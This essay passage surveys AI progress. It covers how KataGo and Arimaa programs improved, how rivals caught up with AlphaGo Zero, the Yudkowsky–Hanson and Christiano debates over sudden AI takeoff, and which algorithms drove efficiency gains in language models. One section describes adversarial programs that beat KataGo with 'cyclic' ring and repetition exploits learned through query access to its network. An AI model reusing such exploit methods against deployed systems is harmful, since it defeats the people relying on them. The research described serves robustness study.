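Wu's earlier program, Sharp, played Arimaa, a board game that the computer engineer Omar Syed invented in 2002 to be easy for people and hard for computers. A player can move up to four steps in a turn, which gives about 17,000 legal moves on average. Human players beat the top programs every year until 2015, when Sharp won seven of nine games against three strong opponents.

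In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu estimates that Sharp gained about 400 Elo points in the year before that match. Code that picked out promising tactical moves added 80 points, and better evaluation of whether pieces were near enemy pieces they could beat added nearly 80. A penalty for crowding strong pieces together added about 35, and better evaluation of desperate attacks added about 15.

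These four changes add up to about 210 points, slightly more than half of the total. The rest came from many minor changes, faster code, and probably from changes that made each other more effective. For example, once Sharp could pick out the promising moves, it could safely spend less time searching the others.

Whether this supports Hanson's view depends on how many small changes there were. If Sharp had 40 improvements that year, the top tenth was the four largest, which supplied just over half of the gain. If it had 20, the top tenth was the two largest, which supplied about 40 per cent. Either way, the largest change supplied only a fifth of the gain. A version that is 80 points stronger than the previous one wins only about 61 per cent of games against it.

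Sharp's results jumped even though no single change was very large. At two minutes a move, its rating on the main Arimaa website rose by 137 points between 2010 and 2014, then by 315 in the next year. That put it about eight years ahead of its 2010–2014 trend. If the trend starts in 2008, when the program was much weaker and improving faster, it was only about two years ahead. Wu made a lot of progress that year, partly by chance. He told Harvard's engineering school that one of his experiments had happened to produce a huge improvement.

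Wu's figures cover only two programs, both by the same person, and describe improvements to methods that already worked. They measure gains on scales where each step multiplies the odds of winning or the speed of training, and they do not measure economic value. The two network changes in AlphaGo Zero added about 600 points each, far more than any gain Wu measured, though the points come from different tests and are not strictly comparable.

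### How quickly rivals caught up

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so other teams could not test their programs against it. We can measure how long they took to build programs that beat the best professionals, and what this cost, but not exactly when any of those programs matched AlphaGo Zero's final strength.

The Chinese company Tencent was close behind. Its program Fine Art won a major computer Go tournament in March 2017, two months after AlphaGo Master's 60 wins and seven months before DeepMind published its new methods. In January 2018, Fine Art beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. This win is strong evidence that Fine Art was well above human level a year after Master, but games against people don't show how it would have done against DeepMind's programs.

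Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. It went on to win all 20 of its games against top professionals. Facebook trained the final version on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, which is broadly similar to the 41 TPU-years that Wu estimates for AlphaZero's main Go run, although the chips are different. At that point, only an organization with a large data centre could have copied DeepMind's result quickly.

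Leela Zero, an open-source project, began in late 2017 and ran on GPU time donated by volunteers, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). By 2019 its best networks were much stronger than ELF's. Leela Zero had a larger network than ELF, and it was also helped by training on some games from ELF's networks, which Facebook had made public.

KataGo needed little enough computing power that an individual or a small company could train it. In 2019 Wu trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF, which implies a lead of about 70 Elo points. By late 2020, people had used Wu's code to train programs to strong amateur level or better within days on a single GPU.

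DeepMind's lead over the next program that could beat top professionals therefore lasted about a year, or about 16 months counting only programs that anyone could download. That was long enough for DeepMind to win every famous match. The length of the lead also depended on DeepMind's willingness to publish. ELF, Leela Zero and KataGo all followed its papers, and their developers might have needed much longer if they had known only the match results.

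### What "superhuman" means

KataGo kept improving. By 2022 its developers and volunteers had trained it for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one GPU, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Yet the paper also reports that a program trained to attack KataGo won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version running 4,096 simulations a move. KataGo needs only 64 simulations a move to play better than any person.

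The attacking program trained by playing thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only what worked against that opponent and did not become a better Go player in the usual sense. It had access to the KataGo network's output for any position, but not to the network's weights. It learned to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring. While KataGo played as if the ring were safe, the attacker surrounded the ring from outside and captured it.

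People can learn to use this "cyclic" attack themselves, and they can easily learn to defend against it. An Elo rating assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weaker ones even more often, and this attack breaks that assumption. A program's rating measures its average results against the opponents it has played, so it may not reflect a weakness that none of them has exploited. A large Elo lead also does not guarantee a win against a competitor with far fewer resources.

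KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker further, it won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. KataGo's developers then added examples of that attack too, but another version of the attacker won 56 per cent of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move.

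Tseng and colleagues found another kind of weakness in the December 2023 network. One attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing. With 512 simulations a move, KataGo lost 91 per cent of its games against this attacker, which took only 6 per cent as much computation to train as KataGo. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

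They then tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5 per cent as much training as the defender won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 simulations a move. It used another version of the ring. The versions look much alike to a person, but the defender had not learned the general pattern.

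To test whether the network's design caused the weakness, the team built a professional-level Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Cyclic attacks beat it too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them and training doesn't correct them.

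## What AlphaGo Zero shows about future jumps: the dispute

Yudkowsky reopened the foom debate in October 2017, when he argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence for his side. Hanson soon replied. Both accepted that a program that only plays Go is far from a general AI, but they disagreed about whether its success should change estimates of how general AI will arrive.

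### The 2017 exchange

People spent centuries working out opening sequences and tactics for Go, and experts taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better than programs that did. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be saying that the need for accumulated human knowledge would prevent an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. If a program could do better without such knowledge, lacking it might not be much of an obstacle.

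Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people without using human know-how. Computers sort lists and fit regression lines far better than anyone can by hand. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and thought it deserved praise, but argued that finding one more doesn't show that the set of tools is nearly complete. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was different because it replaced a complicated system instead of being added to it. That is a fair point, though AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games first, already had most of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

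Yudkowsky next pointed to the program's simplicity. He recalled Hanson expecting AI to need many specialized parts from many companies, but in AlphaGo Zero one neural network did nearly everything. Hanson agreed that architecture matters a lot in a simple tool. But programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, he argued, and their main difficulty is managing that complexity. For example, a hospital's records system and a bank's accounts system may use the same database and sorting routines, but nearly all the work of building each goes into details that the other doesn't need.

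Hanson thinks the best evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be is the complexity of existing ones, such as the human brain. But the brain shows only that its level of complexity is enough, and something much simpler might also work.

Yudkowsky also thought that, if Hanson were right, no single lab should have been able to get so far ahead. He suggested that others could not copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at using published ideas, or both. Hanson saw nothing unusual in a small, secretive team making a big improvement to one product, but he doubted that such a team could lead in everything at once, because a general AI would need about as wide a range of abilities as a national economy. Nations grow more steadily than firms because they draw on innovations from a great many teams. The lead in Go was short, since other programs could beat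 top professionals within about a year. If Google's chips explained part of that lead, that part came from unequal resources rather than a big insight.

Yudkowsky's last argument was about how fast AI could improve. In 2008 he had mostly argued that an AI would improve quickly by redesigning itself. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, yet in two years Go programs went from losing to professionals in games without a handicap to playing far better than any person. He concluded that developers could get "things that look like FOOM" without self-improvement.

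Progress in Go only loosely resembles foom as Yudkowsky defines it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, quotes his definition of foom as a process that takes weeks or hours and produces a system that can quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. Progress in Go took two years, and the resulting system could only play Go.

The program's three days of training are even less relevant to the trend. Katja Grace, in an exchange reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, explains that she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean that one system does much better than the previous one. Sudden improvement during a system's own training matters only if the system ends up far ahead of earlier ones. So the relevant figure for AlphaGo Zero is its lead over the old trend in Go, roughly 9 to 12 years.

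Hanson thought that even a large jump in one narrow field was weak evidence about AI progress as a whole. He considered that progress slow when averaged over all the things people do, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks much too long, but progress need not come in jumps, since AI could reach human level soon through many quick, small steps.

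Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He expected Hanson's side to fall back on the claim that many facts about the real world are hard to learn, however fast an AI can think. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was wrong.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He said this was because reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. But an event supports one theory over another only to the extent that the first theory made it more likely. AlphaGo can therefore favour Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's even though it surprised them both, but it supports his view less strongly than it would have if he had predicted it.

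### Is one big jump like one big earthquake?

Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to an unusually large earthquake, or to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that anyone who already knows such events vary enormously in size should expect a huge one now and then, and shouldn't change their estimate of the distribution much when one happens. When critics answered that a surprising event must be evidence of something, Hanson agreed, but said that every day without an attack is also weak evidence that attacks are rare or small. Over a long enough period, the evidence from the attack and from the quiet days may cancel out.

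Bayes' rule makes it possible to test this. To compare two theories, multiply the odds between them by how much more likely one made the evidence than the other did:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under theory A ÷ chance under theory B)

Suppose advances in some technology follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of either 1.2 or 3. In the search model of innovation, a new record has a 6.3 per cent chance of being at least ten times as good as the old one if the index is 1.2, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it is 3. If we pick one record at random and it is at least ten times as good as the one before, the evidence favours the heavier tail, with an index of 1.2, by about 63 to 1.

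But nobody picked AlphaGo Zero at random. People discussed it because it was more impressive than other recent advances. If p is the chance that any one record is at least tenfold, the chance that the largest of n records is at least tenfold is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 100 records, the chance is 99.9 per cent under the first theory and 9.5 per cent under the second, so the evidence favours the heavier tail by only about 10 to 1. For 1,000 records, the chances are almost 100 per cent and 63 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1.

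The table shows how likely the heavier tail should now seem to somebody who first gave it a 50 per cent chance, and to somebody who first gave it 10 per cent.

| Evidence | Odds for index 1.2 against 3 | Started at 50% | Started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random record is at least tenfold | 63 to 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Largest of 100 is at least tenfold | 10 to 1 | 91% | 54% |
| Largest of 1,000 is at least tenfold | 1.6 to 1 | 61% | 15% |
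| Largest of 100 is almost exactly tenfold | 1 to 23 | 4% | 0.5% |

The last row supports Hanson most strongly. If the index were 1.2, the largest of 100 records would typically be about 60 times as good as the one before it. If it were 3, the largest would typically be about five times as good. A largest record that is ten times as good therefore favours the thinner tail, with an index of 3, by about 23 to 1. The other 99 records are evidence too, like Hanson's days without an attack, so people who consider only the biggest event can reach the opposite conclusion from those who count them all.

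Hanson conceded that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. Under the same model, two successive tenfold records would favour the heavier tail by about 4,000 to 1 if we had picked the pair beforehand. Even if we had searched through 100 records to find them, the ratio would be about 3,100 to 1, because a thin tail would almost never produce such a pair.

The calculation assumes independent draws, but the same company built AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero with many of the same ideas. Although they look like two lumps in a row, the second might be what Hanson would call an aftershock. A large jump from a different team in an unrelated field would be much better evidence.

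Hanson's comparison also depends on how sure we already were about the distribution. Scientists have measured so many earthquakes that one more hardly changes their estimate. Nobody has a similar record of AI advances, so Hanson relied on research about innovation in general. That research leaves the shape of the tail uncertain, since economists disagree about whether the financial value of patents has a lognormal tail or a much heavier one. Someone who is unsure about the tail should learn more from one large event than a seismologist would.

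We can't use the calculation to decide how much to learn from AlphaGo itself, because the size of its jump depends on how we measure it. A gain of five stones is also roughly a thousandfold gain in the odds of winning. We also don't know how many other projects people would have talked about if their advances had been as dramatic. If we count only a few dozen AI projects, AlphaGo is fairly strong evidence of a heavy tail, but if we count thousands of software projects, it is very weak evidence.

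### Christiano's explanation: nobody had tried very hard

Paul Christiano accepts that AlphaGo was a jump but thinks it came from unusual conditions. In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. Individual programmers had set the standard in Go until a large lab took an interest, and he would expect that change to produce a jump of a few years.

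A simple model shows why. Suppose a program gains the same amount of strength each time the number of people working on it doubles. Adding 18 people to a team of 2 gives 3.3 doublings, while adding 18 to a team of 2,000 gives about a hundredth of a doubling.

Christiano expected the AI industry to look like the second case by the time it built anything powerful enough to transform the world. He guessed in 2021 that companies were spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and expected this to grow until they had invested trillions. With that much invested, he thought, somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He would be surprised if a company spent $1 billion on a project and then earned $100 billion a year from it.

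Yudkowsky answered that total spending doesn't help if none of it goes to the right place. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with total spending on travelling machines, and the first nuclear reactor's budget was tiny compared with spending on military research. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of similar size and with comparable hardware was building anything like it. He thought the first really dangerous AI could also be a strange prototype on the edge of a rich industry.

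Christiano came back to this a few days later, in a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He said that spending on software in general was never a reason to think Go programs were hard to improve, because hardly any of it went to Go. On this view, Yudkowsky's argument for a similar jump in general AI needed it to be true that few people were working on the abilities that would give someone a decisive advantage. It was not enough for one team to have a cleverer idea than the rest.

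This is a good explanation of Go, but it is hard to test elsewhere unless somebody defines the field in advance. After any surprise, we can define the field as just the winning method and say that few people were working on it. Powered flight, for example, was a small field in 1903, but flight including balloons and airships was not so small. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano did make a more definite prediction, that almost all profits from AI would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years earlier.

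They also disagreed about how large the jump in Go was. Christiano first put AlphaGo Zero about 6 years ahead of the trend. He then noticed that it was rated about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. If programs had been gaining 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in 5, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to about 10 years to account for better hardware and inflated ratings, which is close to the estimate of 9 to 12 years from DeepMind's ratings. He agreed that this was much more than he had first thought.

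Yudkowsky distrusted measuring the gap in stones, since someone looking back could keep trying measures until the jump disappeared. Christiano replied that he used a stone only as a fixed number of Elo points, and that the chart of earlier progress was made before AlphaGo. Hindsight therefore doesn't explain that trend line, though nobody in 2014 could have predicted from it that a large lab was about to join in.

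Even a steady trend may depend on a lucky discovery. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who points out that before AlphaGo, programs relying on tree search alone were no longer improving much and had never reached the level of human champions. On this view, progress stays on trend only if somebody finds a new method when the old one stops yielding gains, and a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that somebody will.

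Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks what happened inside DeepMind. The public saw one program beat a professional, but the company may have tried many designs first. If its second-best design was nearly as good, progress was smoother than it looked from outside. DeepMind's published tests give part of the answer, because programs with one component missing were often several hundred points weaker. The tests don't show how many earlier designs failed or how strong those designs were.

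Issawiki also asks whether a commercial incentive, such as a billion-dollar prize, would have removed the jump. Nobody can test this, but the two views differ on it. Christiano would expect the prize to fill in the missing steps, while Yudkowsky would be unsure.

### Would general AI be a special case?

AlphaGo would matter less to forecasts if there were other good reasons to expect a jump to general AI. AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for such a jump and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

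Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. People have achieved far more than chimpanzees, although the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains. He thinks this shows that a small change in design can produce a huge increase in general ability. AI Impacts and Christiano both reply that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so it may have left easy improvements in those abilities unused. They argue that AI companies will be trying to make their products useful, so they should find such improvements earlier. The essay on Yudkowsky and Christiano's dispute compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, and whose sales shoot up overnight when it finally does.

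This explains how a jump could have happened in evolution without happening in AI, but it doesn't show that useful, slightly less general systems must come first. Yudkowsky complained that his opponents treated smooth progress as the default and then only had to find possible flaws in each counterexample.

Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, which somebody will find all at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and that discontinuities are rare anyway. But it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it wrote this, and its later survey found many more, which weakens the answer.

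Some of the arguments depend on developers being able to quickly run a huge number of copies of a general AI once they have trained one. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one.

Thresholds, such as the range an aeroplane needed to cross the Atlantic, are a better argument for jumps. AI Impacts replies that people will spend money to reach a valuable threshold, and that the cost will offset much of the gain. Suppose a gun is worth a hundred times more if its bullets travel at 500 metres a second, and current guns reach only 100. Makers will pay up to nearly a hundred times the usual cost to reach 500. The speed of the best gun might then jump, but buyers would pay far more for it, so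 value for money would jump less. This reply holds only if the makers know about the threshold and can see how to reach it, which is much of what Yudkowsky doubts.

Self-improvement could also produce something like a jump. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else. It would take the argument more seriously if someone measured how AI ability affects the speed of AI research and found an effect large enough to imply explosive growth. Yudkowsky thinks the loop has a threshold, like a nuclear reactor, and could go from weak to runaway in a month or less. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI for years before it becomes great at it.

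The review also considers AlphaZero. AI Impacts had not checked whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity. It said, though, that one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure people had already been trying to improve, would make it expect more of them and would suggest that the widespread belief in AI jumps had some basis. Go only partly meets this test, because the gain came in several steps and only a few people at a time had worked on Go programs.

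### How Go differs from other work

Go has exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero can correctly calculate the board position after any sequence of moves and examine thousands of possible futures. A company considering a price increase can't do this, because it has to guess how customers and competitors will react. A system planning far ahead in the real world would have to base each guess on earlier guesses. This makes a jump like AlphaGo Zero's less likely outside games.

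Practice in Go also takes very little time. A laboratory running a thousand day-long trials at once would need more than 13 years to match the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Yudkowsky would answer that a better learner might need far fewer trials, and people do learn most jobs without millions of attempts. Some other fields also allow fast trials. A computer can test a program in seconds, so Go is a better guide to programming than to medicine or construction.

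Every game of Go has a clear winner, which gives the program a reliable signal to learn from. The quality of a business plan is a matter of opinion, and it may take years to learn who was right. The lack of a clear signal should also slow progress, but it is less of a barrier than it seemed in 2017. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and they ran to several pages and are hard to check.

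Strength at Go is a single quantity, while general ability covers thousands of tasks. Independent jumps in different tasks would average out, as they do across the firms in an economy. This is the main reason to think Hanson is right that jumps are less likely in broad systems than in narrow ones. But jumps would not average out if one method improved performance on many tasks at once, as AlphaZero's did in three games. So breadth makes jumps less likely only if different abilities depend on separate innovations. Hanson thinks they do, and Yudkowsky thinks they mostly don't.

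Go also has one agreed measure of strength. Where there is no such measure, it is harder to tell whether a jump has happened. That is a reason to be less sure of any trend, but not a reason to expect more or fewer jumps.

Other differences suggest that general AI could improve *more* suddenly than Go programs did. A stronger Go program is no better at designing Go programs, whereas an AI that could do research might speed up work on its successor. Go programs also can't improve beyond perfect play, and we don't know whether any similar limit would stop a general AI soon after it passed human level.

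Most of the differences between Go and general work that affect how fast a system can learn make AlphaGo Zero a poor guide to sudden progress in general work. It is an even worse guide to what would happen if AI did most AI research, because nothing like that happened in Go.

### What would change their minds

In a podcast that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Besides two big lumps in a row and unusual citation data, Hanson asked for a formal dataset of software projects. If some kinds of AI program produced much larger and more widely useful gains than other software, researchers could use the dataset to estimate how likely one small team was to get far ahead of everyone else. Nobody seems to have built one.

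Yudkowsky named some evidence that would count against his view. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Cotra asked what he would think if the difference between chimpanzees and people turned out to be mostly brain size. He said that would be a very different world, in which intelligence was less dangerous by default, and that it would affect his views on how quickly AI would take off. In the earlier exchange, he had said that if world output grew by 10 per cent in a year, clearly because of AI, Christiano's forecast would look much more like it was coming true.

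Christiano thought a gradual path more likely, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He told Yudkowsky that their views would be closer if research spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because much of the money would then go to problems that people had barely worked on.

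Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about speed than their argument suggests. Christiano expects AI output to double about once a year until AI does most of the research, then in six months, then in three. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had given a range of two hours to a couple of years for AI to go from below human level to far above it, and that the longer time applied if progress was like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expects this to take roughly a couple of years. They disagree more about whether weaker systems would already have changed the world by then.

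Yudkowsky and Christiano took a long time to find something to bet on, because both expected existing trends to continue for a while. They eventually chose whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 per cent chance, and Christiano gave it 8 per cent. AI reached the standard in time. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano, if this were the only evidence.

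But the bet was a poor test of whether progress comes in jumps. Christiano had said that a win would mainly make him expect powerful AI sooner. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the Google and OpenAI systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold.

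## Which algorithms produced the gains in language models

Economists have measured how much of the value of patents comes from the best few. We can ask the same question about language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their developers published many of the methods they used. Researchers can retrain a model without one method and measure how much worse it gets, as Wu did with KataGo.

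Language models improve when developers use more computation to train them or use the same computation more efficiently. A new method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation makes training three times as efficient. Gains from different methods should multiply, so a threefold gain and a twofold gain would together make training six times as efficient.

The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a real text. At a loss of 5.3 the typical probability is about 0.5 per cent, and at 2.5 it is about 8 per cent.

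### Estimates from past models

In 2024, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and colleagues compared language models from different years. They used a regression to find the yearly rate of improvement that best fits the models' sizes, training data and performance. Their results imply that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Ho, lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error ranges from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by fitting a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far.

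Developers often keep their training budgets secret, so all these estimates rest on little data. The labs with the best methods also tend to have the most computation, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Ho accepts that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 estimate.

The regression also assumes that a new idea gives the same gain to models of every size. If an idea helps large models more, efficiency will seem to rise each year as models grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. A dataset with many small recent models and large old ones could separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of scale, but newer models have mostly used more computation.

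Ablations avoid much of this trouble because the researcher holds everything fixed except the part being tested. But they cover only the changes researchers chose to test, and usually only in small models, because large ones cost too much to retrain.

### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the standard design for language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while large commercial models have many billions. They swapped one feature at a time for an older or alternative version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

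| Newer feature | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's training steps | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a different formula inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | 1.09 times |
| Newer schedules for reducing the training steps | Under 1.05 times |

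These gains are small and may still be overestimated. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older features. Based on separate tests of those features, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works worse in a modern design than in the one it came from. Similarly, the losses from removing AlphaGo's parts one at a time added up to more than its whole lead. However, the 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7.

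Gundlach and colleagues also tested the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the Transformer. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running summary of it, while a Transformer can access earlier words directly. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, a gain far smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Why the Transformer's gain has no single size

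Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 29 million and 20 million parameters. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of computation:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. No model can get below a loss of about 1.9 on this text, because the next word is never fully predictable. A is 86.2 and a is 0.093 for the modern Transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows because its exponent, a, is larger.

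To calculate the Transformer's gain, we set the two losses equal, solve for the computation that the LSTM needs, and divide by the Transformer's computation, C. This gives

gain = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

which is about 0.0000094 × C^0.388.

| Transformer's training operations | Loss it reaches | Computation an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.4 | 6 times as much |
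| 10^18 | 3.7 | 91 times as much |
| 10^21 | 2.9 | 1,300 times as much |

With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 15. If the two exponents were equal, C would cancel out of the formula and the gain would be the same at every scale. The curves cross at around 10^13 operations. Below that, the LSTM would be the better design if the curves held for models that small.

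The retro and modern Transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the newer features in the first table seem to give roughly constant gains. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) likewise reports nearly identical exponents for different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters.

Another gain that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, and they demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

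Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules. With 10^23 operations, the 2020 rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters, trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives one with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. A developer who followed the Chinchilla formula could match the larger model's loss with about a seventh of the computation. With 10^20 operations, the gain is only about 1.2-fold. Part of this innovation was the correction of a mistake, and a developer who had never followed the 2020 rule would have gained nothing from that correction.

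Gundlach and colleagues used these curves to estimate the total gain by 2023 for a model using about 10^22 operations. That was the trend for notable models that year, though the largest models used far more. They also included "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Based on other papers, they assumed that it doubles efficiency.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of total |
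|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and size | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and all the smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The Transformer's share is far larger than that of any of the six improvements to KataGo, the largest of which supplied 23 per cent. But the Transformer's share combines the effects of several ideas, because the experiment replaced one whole design with another.

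### Did the Transformer cause a jump?

When Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, they trained it with around 10^18 operations. At that scale, the fitted curves give a gain of about 91-fold. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.5-fold a year, so the Transformer would have been worth about five years of progress. But that average includes the Transformer's own contribution. Without it, progress averaged only about 1.5-fold a year, and the same gain would be worth about 12 years. AI Impacts counts a gain as a discontinuity if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. These figures don't give the rate before 2017, so we can't tell whether the Transformer would qualify.

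Much of the Transformer's gain came later, as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year with the usual increase in computation, even if nobody improves the design. Researchers will therefore find rapid algorithmic progress if they compare each year's best model with an LSTM, but none if they use an ordinary Transformer of the same size as the baseline.

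Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows how much this matters, using the first version of the study, which put the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. The same innovations would have given only a 155-fold gain if developers had never used more than 10^18 operations. A single large innovation can therefore look like a long series of small ones, because its benefits grow gradually as developers use more computation.

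### How reliable is the estimate?

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it at around 10^22 operations by extrapolating from LSTM experiments that stayed below 10^17. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. If the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the losses at 10^16 operations stayed as measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. In the study's first version, the total was 6,930. People have also spent years learning to train large Transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

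The finding that a few innovations supplied most of the gain is more certain than the size of the total gain. Even at a loss of 5.3, which required no extrapolation, the change from LSTM to retro Transformer supplied about 86 per cent of the 7.9-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. If many small innovations made up the rest of the 22,000-fold total, the Transformer and Chinchilla would still account for 72 per cent of it. The top tenth of innovations would then account for well over half of the gain, contrary to Hanson's view, unless the missing innovations are very different from what the experiments suggest.

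In a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic pointed out that the study had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023 and that many of the critic's examples are newer. This is a fair answer about the period, but it means the shares may not describe progress since 2023.

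The study may also have underestimated some innovations. Forethought cites two papers that put the gain from mixture of experts at 7-fold and 20-fold, rather than 2-fold, and found that it grows with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a Transformer deeper partway through training improved the scaling exponent. The gain was 1.55-fold at 10^20 operations and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10^21, and the paper projects 2.7-fold at 10^25. So developers can still find gains that grow with scale, though this one grows much more slowly than the Transformer's did.

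A remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also suggests a skewed distribution. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, he said that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and very occasionally 10-fold. It would take about 13 of the 1.2-fold gains, multiplied together, to equal one 10-fold gain. Whether most progress comes from the large gains depends on how often each size occurs, which he didn't quantify.

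### Better data

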